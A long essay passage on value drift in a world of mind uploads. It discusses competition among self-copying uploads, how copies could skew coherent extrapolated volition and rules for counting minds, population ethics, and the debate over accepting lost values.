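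Some participants object that an AI clever enough to understand human values would see the drift coming, and could fix people's terminal values in place while leaving instrumental ones free to change. Others reply that people can't sort their values so neatly. Someone may eat to live, live to eat, or never have thought about it. They also argue that an AI built to serve the people alive at any given time would have no reason to prefer their ancestors' wishes. The critics are probably right that a capable AI would notice the drift, but it would still have to choose between serving people as they were and as they are now.

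### Competition among uploads

Even if the woman protected her values perfectly, with an AI that never influenced them, values like hers could still disappear if people with different values made more copies of themselves. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how this could happen.

His model is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for copying itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except reproduce, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

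Sotala thinks uploads could go the same way as they lost several of the constraints that now keep people alike:

- Minds are separate. If people could connect their brains and share memories, groups might merge into a single mind that worked better than any individual.
- Desires are hard to change. Someone might edit herself on a bad day to feel slightly better all the time. She might then find the thought of permanent bliss less repellent and edit herself a little more.
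- People have to do their own thinking. If they could hire software to do their sums, then their talking and then their decisions, they might cut away parts of their brains until no conscious experience was left.
- Nobody can copy the best worker. If copying became the main way to reproduce, the minds that spread would be those that could get the most hardware to run on.

The second resembles the 20 edits, except that the reward is the pleasant feeling itself. The last doesn't require any individual's values to change. Suppose that 1% of uploads have no interest in friends, music or rest, and that this lets them earn enough to make 10% more copies in each round than the others do. Their ratio to the others grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, from 1:99 to more than 99:1 after 97 rounds. If a round takes a week, that is less than two years.

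Goal preservation therefore doesn't protect against selection, and it may make things worse. Uploads who have friends and music but refuse to edit themselves can't keep up with uploads who have neither. If they edit themselves to compete, they lose what they were trying to save, much like the AIs in Miller and colleagues' most competitive environment. Sotala doubts that even a single world authority could stop this, and expects humanity to vanish eventually.

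Readers of the essay disputed this in several ways. One thought the argument was strong but pointed out that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction. People have shed many constraints since the Stone Age and have more music and stories than ever, which is some evidence against Sotala. But these changes happened among people who take decades to raise a child and can't edit what the child wants.

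The same reader mentioned Tierra, a computer simulation in which small self-copying programs also shrank as they evolved, and noted that the programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so no value could be lost. The same was true of Spiegelman's RNA. An economy of uploads would be more complicated, because workers would need customers, and customers who enjoyed jokes would pay workers who could tell them. This demand might preserve much of human nature as long as minds that wanted it owned enough of the hardware. It would not help if the customers were subject to the same selection, or if workers could produce jokes without finding them funny.

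Commenters also questioned whether the change would be bad. Life at present is often hard, and one commenter hated human nature and looked forward to something better. Another suggested that our successors might seem much better from their own point of view, and asked why anyone should privilege the present. The present isn't automatically right, but selection would tend to favour minds that were content with whatever life had let them spread, so their contentment would be no better evidence that the change was good than the vampires' enthusiasm.

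## Counting copies and merged minds when values are combined

CEV gives every person equal weight, and Yudkowsky would start the calculation from the billions of people alive when it runs. Anyone who can copy themselves could therefore try to increase their influence on the result by making more copies.

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 600 would allow people to delete their own copies and 400 would forbid it. One of the 400 then makes 300 copies of himself, who all share his opinion. Those who would forbid deletion now lead by 700 to 600, although nobody has changed their mind. Even 201 copies would have been enough for a majority. The other side can make copies too, and then the outcome depends on who can afford the most hardware.

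The extra weight that CEV gives to strong, clear wishes doesn't help, because new copies hold their wishes as strongly and clearly as the man they came from. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking a coherent wish to be easier than creating one, which helps anyone who makes copies only to obstruct. Suppose 950 of the townspeople want something, 50 oppose it, and the AI needs 90% agreement before it acts. The opponents would need 901 copies to win a majority, but 56 would bring agreement below 90%.

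### Dr Evil's archive

Wei Dai turned the problem into a story, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. Dr Evil is about to lose a race to build the first superintelligent AI, and his rivals will run CEV in a week. He can upload minds, but his uploads run too slowly for him to catch up. If he made a trillion copies of himself, the rest of humanity would have less than 1% of the weight in CEV. He has storage for only a few hundred separate copies, but a trillion identical ones compress to little more than the size of one. In case the AI counts identical copies as one person, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have so much in common that all trillion just fit in his storage.

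Readers suggested several reasons why the plan might fail. One was that each copy would want to rule the world himself, so the trillion wishes would conflict while everyone else's might cohere. This objection fails if Dr Evil only wants some version of himself to rule, or wants to destroy the world. Another reader expected his extrapolated wishes to be less evil, but a safe procedure can't rely on that. A third pointed out that archived copies are mostly potential people, and that if potential people count, everyone else has even more potential copies than he does. This is probably the best of the three replies, but Dr Evil could overcome this objection by buying more computers and running his copies.

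An honest person could cause the same problem by accident. One commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches to test trillions of hypotheses, planning to merge or discard them once he has his answer. If the CEV calculation starts before then, his branches would outweigh the rest of humanity.

Wei Dai meant the story as evidence against the general idea of giving people what they want and weighting them equally. Someone objected that CEV is a procedure that might produce an ethical theory of this kind, rather than such a theory itself. That is true, but the procedure has to weigh people against each other before it can produce anything.

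### Four ways to count

The AI could count every running copy, every distinct mind, every original person, or only the people alive on a fixed date. The table applies these rules to the town just after the man makes his copies and again ten years later. By then the copies have lived separate lives, and 200 of them have decided that deletion should be allowed. Each score gives the weight for allowing deletion, then the weight for forbidding it.

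| Who counts | Fresh copies | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Every running copy | 600 to 700 | 800 to 500 |
| Every distinct mind | 600 to 400 | 800 to 500 |
| Every original person, whose copies share one vote | 600 to 400 | 600.7 to 399.3 |
| Everyone alive on a date before the copying | 600 to 400 | 600 to 400 |

Counting every running copy protects people from being ignored because of how they came to exist. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the principle that two beings have the same moral status if they differ only in their origin. Under this rule, a copy who has spent ten years making her own friends and forming her own opinions gets a full vote, but so does every copy made to win an argument. Running those copies very slowly would make them cheaper. One commenter suggested weighting minds by how much computation they will perform, which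 would deal with slow copies but still favour the rich.

People who merge lose a vote under this rule, unless they vote before merging. A comment on Wei Dai's story describes an earlier trick of this kind. Three people are sharing a pie equally when one, Zaire, splits into two people. Each takes a quarter of the pie, and the two then merge back into one person who has half of it.

If the AI counts distinct minds, making identical copies gains nothing, but someone has to decide how different two minds must be to count separately. If any difference is enough, Dr Evil can get around the rule by giving each copy a unique experience. One proposal is to count a copy by its hours of unique experience, so that one different hour in a life of 300,000 hours would add 1/300,000 of a person. The commenter who proposed this thought that ten trillion such copies would still overwhelm humanity, but they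 would add up to only about 33 million people. Outweighing eight billion people would take more than two quadrillion copies, so the measure makes cheating much harder, though not impossible.

The same commenter suggested treating everyone with the same goals as one person, or counting the first in full, the second as a tenth, the third as a hundredth, and so on. No group could then have more than 10/9 of a vote. Either rule would stop Dr Evil, but if each side in the town had a single set of goals, 600 people would have almost the same weight as 400. Agreement would hardly count, although CEV is supposed to measure it. Another reader compared a similar proposal to an election with one vote per party, in which a few cranks would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats.

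A rule that weights minds by how much they differ would give copies more weight as they grow apart, which seems right. But it would also give a couple less weight as they became more alike over forty years of marriage, and only one vote if they merged their minds.

Giving one vote to each original person removes the reward for copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. A similar proposal made online would give people their moral weight at birth, like citizenship. If the clinic destroyed the woman's body, her upload would inherit her weight, and any copies of the upload would have to divide it or agree on how to use it. People who merged could combine their shares, so Zaire would gain nothing by splitting and merging.

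This rule is least fair to copies that have grown apart. If each copying divides a share in half, someone produced by ten successive copyings has 1/1,024 of a vote, even if she has since lived for a century and disagrees with all the others. The rule also rewards people for building minds that are nobody's copy, or for editing a copy until it seems to be someone new. And if merged minds keep all their votes, an employer who merged with 10,000 workers and dominated the resulting mind could control 10,001 votes.

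Counting only the people alive on a fixed date excludes copies made later. Yudkowsky similarly begins with the people alive at the start, who would decide whether to include anyone else, such as chimpanzees. But people who know the date in advance can make copies before it. A date in the past avoids this, but commenters on Wei Dai's story couldn't agree on which one would be fair. Using the year 2000 rewards groups that had grown since 1900, and it isn't obvious why their growth was more legitimate than Dr Evil's. One answer was that he did it on purpose, but Rome also reduced Carthage's population on purpose, and nobody proposes extra votes to make up for that. If the rule counts only people who are still alive when the AI runs, Dr Evil can also increase his share of the count by murdering his opponents.

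Copies made after the date have no weight of their own, however much they change, and their wishes matter only if people on the list care about them. Two people who merge later still count as two, although the merged mind may want something that neither of them wanted.

Readers also suggested ways to avoid choosing a rule for counting minds. One proposal was to have a few moral philosophers choose the rule after extrapolation, but somebody would have to choose the philosophers. Another was to ask everybody what was fair, but Dr Evil's copies might honestly answer that he should be in charge. A third was to count all possible humans. Wei Dai replied that this needs a definition of "human", and that whoever decides what a typical human mind is can determine the result. Using the average of existing people would again let Dr Evil skew the result by copying himself.

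### Votes and reproduction

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of minds. They allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies while recognising that they have the same moral status as anyone else. A copy can have a full claim not to suffer without having a full vote, as a child does today.

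The case for regulating reproduction doesn't depend on prejudice against computers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Some would have children they couldn't support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would probably issue a limited number of permits or require parents to put up enough money for each child's needs. If those rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for uploads. Without such rules, an equal basic income for humans and uploads would fall until a human could no longer live on it.

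If copying were limited, a town could give every copy a full vote without letting anyone flood the electorate. A limit suits elections better than CEV, because a town can correct a bad limit before the next election, while a CEV calculation might settle some things permanently. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* raises a deeper objection, comparing the list to an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and arguing that the Declaration's whole picture of the world will not survive an intelligence explosion. A permit for "one copy" does assume that someone can tell where one mind ends and another begins.

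### When the number of lives is a choice

Counting votes settles who decides, but an extrapolation may also have to say how many people there should be, and uploading would make that question urgent. Shulman and Bostrom give the example that the energy to sustain one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that they blur the difference between one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. The second possibility is enough to raise the question of population size, since it requires only ordinary minds in large numbers.

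Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how adding people can lead somewhere unwelcome. In this version, the numbers measure how good each life is, and any life above zero is worth living:

- World A has 10 people at level 10.
- World A+ has the same 10 people at level 10, and 10 more at level 4 in a separate place.
- World B has 20 people at level 8.

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, because nobody has lost anything and the extra people are glad to be alive. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. So B can't be worse than A. Most people would accept that, but we can repeat the process. Each round doubles the population and lowers the welfare level by a fifth. After 20 rounds, about 10.5 million people live at level 0.12, with lives barely worth living. By the same reasoning, this world is no worse than A. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion"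 for the claim that such a world would be better than one of excellent lives. With uploads, someone could carry out each round by starting more programs and dividing the hardware differently.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can avoid all conclusions of this kind at an acceptable price. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he showed that no ranking of populations can meet all five of these conditions:

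- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.
- General non-extreme priority: for some number n, giving n people very good lives instead of barely good ones at least makes up for one other person being slightly worse off, whatever that person's level and whoever else exists.
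- Non-elitism: lowering one person slightly, to a level still above that of some worse-off people, is at least compensated if enough of those people rise to the same level. This holds whoever else exists, as long as their levels lie within the same range.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of lives at some level below zero such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many such people there are.
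- Weak quality addition: whatever population already exists, adding some group of people with very good lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The proof assumes that if population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It also assumes that a finite number of slight steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. It doesn't assume that every two populations are comparable, so treating some as incomparable doesn't avoid its conclusion.

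The simplest response is to add up everyone's welfare and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. This gives up weak quality addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh anything. In 2021, a large group of philosophers and economists argued that a theory can be adequate even if it implies this conclusion. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that adding up welfare could require humans to give all their resources to digital minds that make better use of them, and then die out.

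Using the average avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but fails weak non-sadism. If we add one miserable person at level −1 to world A, the average falls from 10 to 9. If we instead add 20 people at level 4, the average falls to 6, so adding the miserable person ranks as better. Subtracting a fixed amount from every life's level before adding them up has the same drawback. If the amount is 5, the miserable person counts as −6 and the 20 others count as −20 in total.

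Another response is to care about making people happy, but not about creating extra happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they find it more plausible to give existing people some extra weight. They also note that, with uploads, it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The woman's copy could therefore count as either an extra happy person or a benefit to her.

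Some philosophers instead reject one of the assumptions. They either allow "better than" to be circular or hold that no number of barely good lives could equal one excellent life. A circular ranking would leave an extrapolation with the pizza eater's problem. Philosophers who take the other view have to explain why one of the slight steps between an excellent life and a barely good one makes an enormous difference.

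Shulman and Bostrom's most practical suggestion is a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare would lose almost nothing, and humans might still get more than 90% of what they could want because total resources would be so large. This doesn't resolve the theorem, but it may let people who reject different conditions accept the same arrangement.

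### Near-copies and merged minds

All this assumes that we can count lives. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, all else being equal, running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests this view with a case in which you learn that everyone you know lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different places without affecting each other. If someone switched off 99 of them, nobody in the remaining copy would notice, and no thought or memory would disappear from the universe. Many people would still hesitate to call that harmless.

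If identical copies count once and different ones count separately, changing a single memory could double the combined value of two lives. We could avoid this jump by making a copy's value depend on how much it differs from the others. A copy that was 99.9% the same might then add only 0.1% of a life. That seems reasonable for the millionth copy of a pleasant afternoon, but less so for pain. If a clinic tortured a woman and a copy of her made that morning, it would be hard to tell the copy that her pain added almost nothing, and odd to leave it out when deciding whether to stop the torture.

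Merging creates a problem even if everyone agrees on how to count copies. Chan, who studies how utilitarians should add up welfare when minds can split and merge, asks whether it would be worse to merge everybody into one mind that then suffers terribly. The philosopher Tim Campbell has written about a similar case, in which 1,000 people are about to reach the end of their lives. In one version, 999 die painlessly and the last suffers at level −100. In the other, all 1,000 merge into a single mind, which suffers at level −100. Adding up experiences gives −100 both times, because only one mind suffers. But in the second version, all 1,000 people may have reason to dread that suffering.

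Chan's solution is to count each distinct perspective once and include what lies ahead of it. The value of a moment t is

V(t) = r(t) + γ Σ P(t → t′) V(t′),

where r(t) is how that moment feels, P(t → t′) is the chance that t′ comes next, and γ sets how much the future counts. Suppose that γ is 1, and that each person has one neutral moment before the suffering. If one person goes on to suffer, the total is −100 for the suffering itself and −100 for the moment that leads to it, or −200. If all 1,000 merge, 1,000 moments lead to it and the total is −100,100.

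This accounts for the dread, but it also counts the same pain many times. Even without merging, the last day of a long life would count again at every earlier moment, and Chan accepts that the theory favours lives that improve over time. The conclusion also depends on whether people survive merging. If merging kills them, the 1,000 people have no more to fear for themselves than the 999 who die painlessly. Some object that very different minds might never be able to merge, but Chan replies that two near-copies are enough. If erasing the difference between them leaves one mind, two people can face a bad future that the usual sum counts once.

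### What "coherent" requires

People who disagree about copies, votes and populations could still accept the same AI. "Coherent" could mean that their extrapolated wishes agree about everything, or only that they agree about what the AI may do. Sarma (2017) argues for the weaker requirement in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. People already live peacefully with neighbours who want different things, and an AI would need only to find outcomes that satisfied everyone within the limits of the available resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but they may if there is only one.

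This makes agreement much easier in a rich world, but copying can use up the surplus. If one of the two people makes a copy of himself, three people want the two apples. However rich people are at the start, wealth per person will fall if the population grows faster than wealth, and copying makes that possible. Even the weaker kind of coherence therefore needs a rule about copies.

CEV also needs a threshold for how much agreement the AI requires before it acts. If the AI acts only on near-unanimous wishes, a small group who think death is good for people could stop it from extending anyone's life. If it requires much less agreement, 99% of people might combine against the other 1%. Yudkowsky acknowledged a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the remaining 20%. He would not write a bill of rights into the starting procedure to prevent this, but he would let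 the programmers, or the Last Judge, refuse to switch the AI on. The CEV calculation can't supply the initial threshold, because it needs one before it can produce an answer.

Some disagreements would remain even if there were plenty for everyone. The AI could let each person in the town set the rules for their own copies, which would satisfy anyone who only wanted to protect theirs. But people who think deletion is murder want to protect other people's copies too. If the AI doesn't intervene because the town can't agree, the deletions go ahead, and the 600 get what they want whichever way the AI counts.

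## Accepting that some values will be lost

Some of the 400 townspeople who want to forbid people from deleting their copies may change their minds after living alongside the practice for years. Others never will, but their grandchildren might not share their view. A value that two fifths of the town now holds could then disappear without anyone showing that it was mistaken. The simplest response to a failed extrapolation is to accept the loss of any value that can't survive in a world with uploads.

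### An exchange about giving up values

In the online discussion behind the argument against a recognisable result, the participant who made the argument agreed that it might leave people to choose between giving up the technology altogether and building an AI that prevented anyone from uploading. He found both options repulsive, and said he wasn't confident enough in his own judgement to justify anything so extreme. He would rather accept that much of what he valued would not survive.

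His dislike of a ban shows how he ranks the options, but not that the lost values matter little. His doubt about his own judgement is a stronger reason to oppose one. If he is wrong about uploads, the woman in the clinic would die under a ban because of his mistake.

A critic answered that if the first speaker cared about something more than his values, they weren't really his values. A musician who sells her violin to pay for her daughter's operation hasn't abandoned her values, because her daughter is one of the things she values. Likewise, whatever makes a ban repulsive to the first speaker, such as a love of freedom, is also one of his values. The critic is right that nobody can decide to give up values without relying on some value to make that decision. But the loss is still real, because the musician no longer has her violin.

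The critic also suggested going ahead and building a friendly AI, which would then allow or forbid uploads depending on whether they were acceptable by our values. This assumes that the AI can derive a consistent verdict from values that conflict about uploads, but whether that is possible is the question at issue.

Somebody else objected that caring about a thing is different from that thing happening, and that one can occur without the other when it helps to commit oneself in advance. For example, a shopkeeper who hates violence might take a pill that makes him certain to fight back, because robbers who know about it will stay away. He loses his aversion to violence, and there is less violence as a result. So a person can sometimes further a value by giving it up. The critic replied correctly that the first speaker had meant something else, since the first speaker expected the values he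 gave up to be less well served.

The first speaker replied that the critic had wrongly assumed he was equally confident in all his values. He already had a good idea of which ones would fail once he had to deal with perfect clones and merging minds, so he could accept losing those without contradicting himself.

This answers the charge of incoherence, because someone can use the values they hold firmly to decide what to do about the ones they hold loosely. However, "confident" could mean either that he is sure a value is worth having or that he expects it to last, and these can be very different.

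Suppose the woman gives an importance of 10 to her husband's not being lonely, 5 to her privacy, and 2 to there being only one of her. She thinks that the chances of these values surviving in a world of uploads are 95%, 60% and 10%. Her expected loss is

10 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.3

out of a total of 17, or about a quarter. If being the only one of her has an importance of 10 instead, her forecast stays the same but her expected loss rises to 11.5 out of 25, or nearly half. Knowing which values will fail doesn't tell her how much she can afford to lose.

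The critic admitted that he had overlooked the word "much" in the first speaker's remark. By then they mainly disagreed about whether "a person's own values" should mean the values they hold now or those they would hold after reflection. The critic hesitated to choose the present values because they were inconsistent, and in logic a contradiction implies every statement.

The discussion ended with a dilemma. Irrational arguments might eventually move someone to a single set of values. If those values differ from the person's present true values, something has been lost. If the person has no true values, the search was pointless. The later self will be content in both cases, so we can't tell from its contentment which has happened.

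### Telling growth from loss

No single test separates growth from loss, but four questions help:

1. Would the earlier self endorse the change on learning what caused it?
2. Did the change come through reasons, so that worse reasons would have changed the person less?
3. Could the person reverse it, and would they still be able to want to?
4. Does the later self understand what they gave up?

The table applies the questions to three changes. In the first, the woman stops believing that a copy of her would be someone else. In the second, the scan has failed and killed her, and her husband pays the clinic to edit away his grief. In the third, she survives as an upload and edits herself to be content all the time.

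| | She sees a copy as herself | He edits away his grief | She becomes permanently content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self endorse it? | Yes, if a good argument persuaded her | Perhaps, if he is suffering badly | Probably not, once she learns that nothing could upset her |
| Did it come through reasons? | It depends on what persuaded her | No | No |
| Could they reverse it? | Yes, until she acts on it | In principle, if he still wants to | In principle, but she would never ask |
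| Do they understand what they gave up? | Yes | Only if he still cares about her | She may remember the facts, but not why they mattered |

People already make a change like the first. *My attitude towards death* (2022) describes people who lost a long-held fear of death by changing their idea of personal identity through meditation, drugs or philosophical argument. The author asks whether this is more like learning a fact or shifting values, but denies that there is a sharp line between the two. If it is like learning a fact, the fear of death may be a common mistake. If it is a shift in values, death is very bad for some people and mostly fine for otherwise similar people. The author finds both conclusions a bit weird.

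One way to find out whether the woman changed a belief or a desire is to refute the argument that persuaded her. If she again fears dying even with a fresh upload, she had probably changed a belief. If she stays calm, the argument may have merely triggered a change in what she wants. It would be sensible to try this before she lets the technician delete anyone, because a deletion can't be undone.

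Whether a widower loses a value when a clinic edits his grief depends on what the clinic changes. Suppose it restores his sleep and dulls the worst of the pain, but he still misses his wife. He can say exactly what he has lost. Like an antidepressant, the edit doesn't work through reasons, but few people would call it a loss of values. If the clinic instead removes the grief by removing his concern for her, he will remember her as he might remember a former neighbour. Someone in great pain may not distinguish the two edits, so he might ask for the first and receive the second. He could protect himself by arranging for the clinic to restore his grief for a week after one year, so that he can decide whether to keep the edit with both conditions fresh in his mind.

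Permanent contentment does worst. With a higher usual mood, the woman could still be upset when something went wrong. But if she feels equally well whatever happens to her husband, she can no longer learn anything about him from her feelings. Permanent contentment also makes later correction unlikely, because she will never feel that anything needs to change.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar illustrates this kind of change with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the film, as a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* describes it, aliens take over sleeping people, who keep all their memories but lose love, ambition, desire and faith. They no longer suffer rejection or failure, they cooperate better, and they think life has improved so much that they start converting everyone else. They can't assess their new values critically. They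 would probably pass a consistency check and report high satisfaction in a survey.

None of the four questions is decisive alone. If only the first counted, a committed racist could veto any improvement in his values. But if he changes after getting to know people he had despised, the change has come through reasons, and he will understand well what he used to believe. Reversibility matters because it limits the harm from getting the other answers wrong, but it isn't evidence of growth, since nobody can reverse growing up.

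### Values we may already have

The woman may lose less than she expects if values that seem alien to her now are already hers. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Transhumanist Values* that this is possible, drawing on a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. According to Lewis, your values are the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thought about them as clearly as you could. A teenager who has heard only advertising jingles may already value string quartets in this sense, even though he doesn't want to listen to one.

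Bostrom thinks the same may be true of posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now. Chimpanzees can't grasp human ambitions or philosophies, and humans may be just as bad at judging what posthumans would care about. If people would want some of those things once they knew them properly, exploring them doesn't require anyone to give up their current values.

This argument shows that posthuman values could be ours, but not that any particular one is. Permanent contentment is also a problem for the argument. The woman would probably have to feel it to be perfectly acquainted with it, and then she would want to go on wanting it. Lewis's requirement of clear thinking might exclude her verdict, but only if we can say what is unclear about the thinking of someone who reasons perfectly well and is never unhappy.

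Bostrom doesn't claim that everything would survive. He points out that nobody can have both the ability to break any habit easily and the ability to form habits that are hard to break. At best, people could easily shed the habits they never chose. However advanced the technology, an upload who could cancel any resolution in a second would gain control of herself but lose a way of binding herself.

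He also accepts that someone might reasonably give up so much of themselves that they no longer counted as the same person, if the parts they cared about survived and flourished. He thinks that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them. By that standard, improving the woman's memory is safer than deleting one of her feelings. Since people may not know which parts they could bear to lose until they understand the options, he recommends exploring carefully and in small steps. Small steps help only if the person taking each one can still judge the earlier ones, because a series of small edits can change someone greatly even if they approve each one.

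### Expecting a loss and approving of it

The economist Robin Hanson accepts losses that Bostrom's argument can't explain away. He expects our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors', and calls this "ok (if not ideal)". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly says that human values already take many forms and will keep evolving alongside AI and other technology.

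Vladimir Nesov objects to both in *Value Deathism*, comparing their attitude to the way people talk about death. People strongly believe that death is almost impossible to avoid, and they also find it terrible. To relieve the tension, some persuade themselves that death is an illusion and others that it is desirable. But whether something can be avoided is a separate question from whether it is good, and Nesov thinks people also confuse the two when they think about values. If later people have different values, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been, even if the change is gradual and the loss is easier to overlook. He argues that this loss isn't acceptable even if it is impossible to prevent.

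Nesov is right that a forecast can't justify a value judgement. The woman's doctor may be certain that her illness will kill her without thinking her death is good. Saying that the distant future is none of our concern doesn't help either. One reader pointed out that nobody would accept $1,000 a year before their death if it meant that someone would torture their family a minute after it.

But several readers doubted that every change in values is a loss even by present standards. One said that his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest but would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. That change would pass the tests of endorsement and reasons. Another reader expected his own values to change as he saw what the future was like, and wanted them to. He wanted future decisions to be made by people who had seen it too, and even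 if he died before then, he would prefer their judgement to a copy of his present opinions.

A third reader suggested that the two sides might have different values in mind. Hanson and Goertzel could mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, which have plainly changed since ancient Greece. Yudkowsky seems to mean values closer to those all human civilisations have shared, such as the view that it is wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life. If so, the history that reassures Hanson is mostly about changes in the first kind of values, such as views on charging interest on loans. It gives little reassurance about the second kind, because our ancestors never had to decide whether to stop feeling love.

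Another objection bears more directly on inconsistent values. A reader argued that what is possible affects what we ought to want, and imagined someone whose terminal value was to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compasses. Mathematicians have proved that this is impossible, and the reader thought such a person should give up the desire as well as the attempt.

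The objection is weak if the obstacle is only practical. A disease that is incurable this year may be curable next year, and wanting a cure may lead somebody to find one. The objection is stronger if the obstacle is logical. The woman's three claims about survival can't all be true, so no technology could satisfy all three, and it isn't clear what Nesov then means by a future that is as good as possible by our values. She can still regret whichever claim she gives up, but there was never a possible future in which she could have kept all three.

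The phrase "ok (if not ideal)" also doesn't distinguish tolerating something from thinking it good. Hanson has since criticised people who worry about AI for treating AIs as outsiders and for wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith, who takes part of this criticism seriously, imagines a community of kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding people whose one unusual trait is that they spend all their spare money on making paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, what they do with their own property is their business, even if everyone else thinks it a waste.

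Carlsmith uses the example to separate two fears about minds with different values. One is that they will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their government, all of which liberal societies have firm rules against. The other is that they will come to steer the future and fill it with things we consider worthless. If they break none of those rules, it is much less clear what grounds liberal principles give for opposing them. He isn't suggesting that AIs with different values would follow those rules. He gives some weight to other people's preferences, but his tolerance doesn't extend to torturing anyone, including digital minds, in the privacy of one's own home.

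This suits Hanson's position when people with different values live side by side. The woman can keep her grief and leave her contented neighbours alone. It is less helpful if the neighbours can copy themselves faster than she can. Tolerance protects her garden, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone like her will exist in a century. Hanson and Nesov could agree that the disappearance of people like her would be a loss and still disagree about how much freedom to give up to prevent it.

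Some losses matter less than others, even to Nesov's side. One reader asked whether he wanted future people to share his values or only wanted the values to be fulfilled. If someone wants no child to go hungry, it is enough that none does, even if later people have forgotten why anyone worried about it. But a wish for people to go on loving each other can't come true unless later people care about each other too.

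### What radical enhancement would cost

Agar rejects the idea that better minds would necessarily be better for us. He favours moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, and opposes radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he says there is nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but that, given his values, it would be unwise for him to become either. People care about Jane Austen's novels because of what the novels show about human beings, and they care about their families in distinctively human ways. Someone whose mind had outgrown these concerns would have lost the pleasures that come with them, but might have other pleasures.

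A slow change doesn't reassure him. Sudden dementia is more frightening than gradual dementia, but a person who doesn't want dementia should try to prevent both.

Agar also responds to the observation that children become adults with different values and are usually glad of it. He thinks parents are right to stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, because the future adult will be better informed and would probably regret the choice. The future adult's view has this authority because most children want to grow up. By the same reasoning, people who expect to undergo radical enhancement should defer to their enhanced selves, but those who don't expect it can ignore an imagined superior who thinks their marriage is worthless.

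Agar's reasoning protects people who have already decided to stay as they are, but it is less help to someone who is still deciding. Her later self has authority over her present choices only if she plans to enhance herself, so she can't use his reasoning to decide whether to plan that.

The reviewer of Agar's book thinks Agar's fears may resemble those of Romans who worried about Christians and white southerners in the United States who worried about racial integration. Both groups saw a threat to values they considered fundamental. These examples show that a feeling of loss doesn't prove a change is bad, though such feelings may sometimes be right. These changes also spread largely through argument and experience, which editing a mind would bypass.

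One of Agar's smaller examples is harder to dismiss. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with a brain chip that did the same could match it, but he would miss the experience Kasparov had of developing his talent over the years. Agar thinks the game might lose its point if every player had a chip. The reviewer replies that there could still be room for ingenuity, which is probably true. But that would be a new pleasure, and it wouldn't replace the satisfaction of slowly getting better at something difficult.

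In *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, Davies (2017) compares Agar's view with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias towards conserving valuable things that already exist. He doubts that people's values would change as severely as Agar predicts. He finds the conservative argument fairly plausible against radical cognitive enhancement, which could endanger people's relationships with those they love, but not against radical anti-ageing treatment, which wouldn't affect their core motivations in the same way. If he is right, how much the woman loses by uploading depends on what she does afterwards. If she thinks at her old speed and simply doesn't age, her marriage may stay much the same. But if she thinks a thousand times faster than her husband, she would wait most of a day, by her own clock, for him to finish a one-minute story.

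Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, challenges Agar's starting point because he sees no sign that people value keeping all their current values. They have children and train for professions knowing that this will change what they care about. So a change in values can be good by the standards of their present values. But in these cases they can observe others who have already changed in the same way. The philosopher Agnes Callard distinguishes such aspiration from an adventure, like that of a young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" without knowing whom she will find. Blackford thinks the first people to enhance themselves radically would be adventurers, and that this is a reason to go slowly. He also wants to ensure that enhancement doesn't undermine people's existing empathy and social bonds, although he sees no duty to remain human.

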